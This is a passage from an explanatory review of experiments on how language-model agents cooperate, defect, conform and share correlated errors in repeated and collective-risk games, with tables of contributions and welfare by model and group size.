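Gemini 3 Pro was still cooperating more than half the time in round nine of ten. Backward induction implies defection from the start, but only if the opponent also reasons backward. Some opponents were simple programs such as tit for tat and grim trigger, against which the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

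Claude's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that the models don't apply backward induction here.

Smaller models show even less foresight. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't reason backward from a known last round. Models smaller than that behaved the same whether or not the game had a fixed end.

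Cooperation in the last round is evidence of how a model responds to incentives only if the model knows that the round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version on this point. The models it tested cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15, but nobody had told them when the game would end.

Claude's last-round cooperation seems to conflict with the finding by Tewolde and colleagues that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defect in dilemmas they play once. The researchers instructed agents to maximise their own points, whereas the sample prompt in Affonso's paper lists the points without stating a goal. The models and games also differed, but an experiment from October 2026 suggests that a stated goal can matter a great deal.

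### Contributions that ignore the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

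If all six contribute a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by exactly reaching the target when p is above 1/2.

The researchers chose five models that companies might run in large numbers, and first had each play with copies of itself. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but gave the player no goal. Another prompt used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player.

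| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Standard prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
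| Best for the group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, although this lowered their payoff and protected nobody. The fifth, Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but about 20 at every other risk level. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

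Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk, so the drop in the third column comes from the stated goal. But even with the goal, only Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini still contributed 20 at 10% risk, because a very risk-averse player would rather have 20 units for certain than take a small chance of losing everything. It can't explain contributions at zero risk.

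When the researchers asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. Their contributions stayed almost the same, so ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the pattern either.

The models reacted to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues paired them with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5% of the variation, whereas it explained half for an agent that always made the best response. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best contribution was the fair share.

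Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which resembled last-round defection. But if the other five contribute their last 2 units and the risk is 90%, Qwen keeps 20 units by contributing and only 2.2 on average by stopping. It stopped just as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't. Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in 2% of games, and one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents reduced the group's success rate from 100% to 37%.

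The study covers one game, with ten repetitions per condition and one phrasing of the goal. The prompt also didn't show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain why some agents kept contributing after the group had reached the target.

### If cooperation is a habit

Agents that contribute to Game B out of habit will do so even when δ is below 0.5, in a single round, among strangers, and when nobody can see what they do. However, their habit gives nobody else a reason to contribute. A defector among three habitual contributors gets 1.2 in every round instead of the 0.6 she would get by contributing, so she does better by defecting at any δ. Grim trigger would deter her if she were patient enough.

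Habit also makes agents harder to influence through incentives. A larger fine or a longer relationship changes which action has the highest payoff, but this has little effect on an agent that doesn't respond to the stakes. Changing incentives would also do little to stop harmful cooperation, which can continue after the incentive that produced it is gone. But one sentence in a prompt can change behaviour that large changes in risk do not affect.

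Tests in which agents play copies of themselves can't show whether the agents cooperate out of habit or to avoid retaliation, because no agent defects and so none has to retaliate. Testers need to add a defector to see whether the others retaliate, and remove the future rounds to see whether cooperation falls.

### Lessons from earlier games

Memory lets players respond to what their partners have done, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks also carries over lessons from other games. Madmoun and Lahlou tested the effect of such lessons in a ten-round public goods game with fines. Some groups first played a series of shorter dilemmas. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that the researchers added to the agents' later prompts.

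Groups that played a series of games and received written lessons averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than groups that played only that game. In 62% of the reasoning that the researchers classified, agents carried over the expectation that cooperation would fail. Groups that played the same series but received bland advice instead of the lessons averaged 251.1 tokens, more than both other sets of groups. The written lessons, rather than the experience of playing, therefore seem to have lowered the average.

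### Hundreds of agents

Running a language model for every move is expensive, so most experiments use small groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this expense by having three models write strategies as programs. They collected 9,216 programs, half from prompts that asked for a selfish attitude and half from prompts for a collective one. The programs played 20-round games in groups of up to 256 and received the number of members who had cooperated, but not their identities.

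The researchers then simulated selection among 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the results for groups of 4 and 64. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 (%) | Welfare, groups of 64 (%) | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
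| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

The collapse in large groups is what theory predicts when members can't single out a defector. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, who then earn more than agents elsewhere. But the temptation to defect also grew with group size. Each unit contributed in the public goods game returned 2 in total, split equally among the group, so contributing one left a player 0.5 worse off in a group of 4 and 0.97 worse off in a group of 64. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, but larger groups remained riskier.

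Much larger groups can agree when nothing is at stake. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again.

Let m be the share of agents with option A minus the share with option B. In nearly all the models, an agent chose A with a probability of about

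½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 69% of the time. A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. The largest groups that could reliably agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes such limits to models' difficulty perceiving the majority in a long list, but De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in performance when models only had to count. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), β held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for three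 newer models.

The agents received no reward, as ScienceAlert noted, so none could gain by disagreeing with the rest. The experiment therefore didn't test cooperation. It does suggest that a large group might settle on an equilibrium through conformity, but that equilibrium could just as easily be universal defection. Agents may also conform less when there is a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger and more accurate models were less likely to follow a unanimous majority that was wrong.

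### Copies that err together

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model and 0.40 between those of different models. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will surprise the others. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Buying agents from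 several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

These studies measured wrong answers and forecasts, not accidental defections, so applying them to repeated games is an inference. Suppose each agent in a 100-player version of Game B accidentally keeps its unit 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one unit is missing in 99.4% of rounds. If the agents are copies that always fail together, all 100 units are missing in 5% of rounds and none in the rest.

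A single missing unit would then prove that a player had defected deliberately. Even if the group stopped cooperating for good after any failure, it could sustain cooperation at a δ of about 0.65, compared with 0.99993 when errors are independent. The pessimistic results about punishing large groups therefore need rechecking for copies. So do the limits on cooperation when some players are bad types, because those results assume that each player's type is independent, whereas copies are more likely to be all good or all bad.

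Shared errors make other safeguards less reliable. Two independent witnesses who each misreport 5% of the time will both be wrong in 0.25% of cases, but two copies could both be wrong in 5%. In Game B with a punisher, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds if it ends only when a contributor and the punisher both fail, but only about 20 rounds if the same fault affects both.

### Flaws or lasting dispositions

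These departures from theory may be flaws in current models. An agent that contributes when there is no risk wastes its user's resources, so users have a reason to replace it. Tewolde and colleagues' simulated selection favoured models that cooperated well under repetition, mediation and contracts, which supports this view. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning models respond more to δ.

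But selection doesn't necessarily favour agents that respond to incentives. In the collective-risk dilemma, a player who contributes less than the others always does better than they do, even if the whole group fails. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of six that always played together, and Qwen did best. After selection, groups reached the target in 47% of games at 90% risk, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Both models mostly followed fixed rules instead of responding to incentives.

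Another interpretation is that training and prompts shape behaviour more than incentives do. In Affonso's tests of the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across successive Google models and fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The 25 models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, so a general lack of strategic ability is unlikely to explain the differences in cooperation.

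Selection could also act on prompts and training. Luna's results suggest that a user may get an agent that responds more to incentives by adding a goal to the prompt, without changing the model. But users don't choose agents only by their payoffs. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, either of which could keep a less profitable agent in use.
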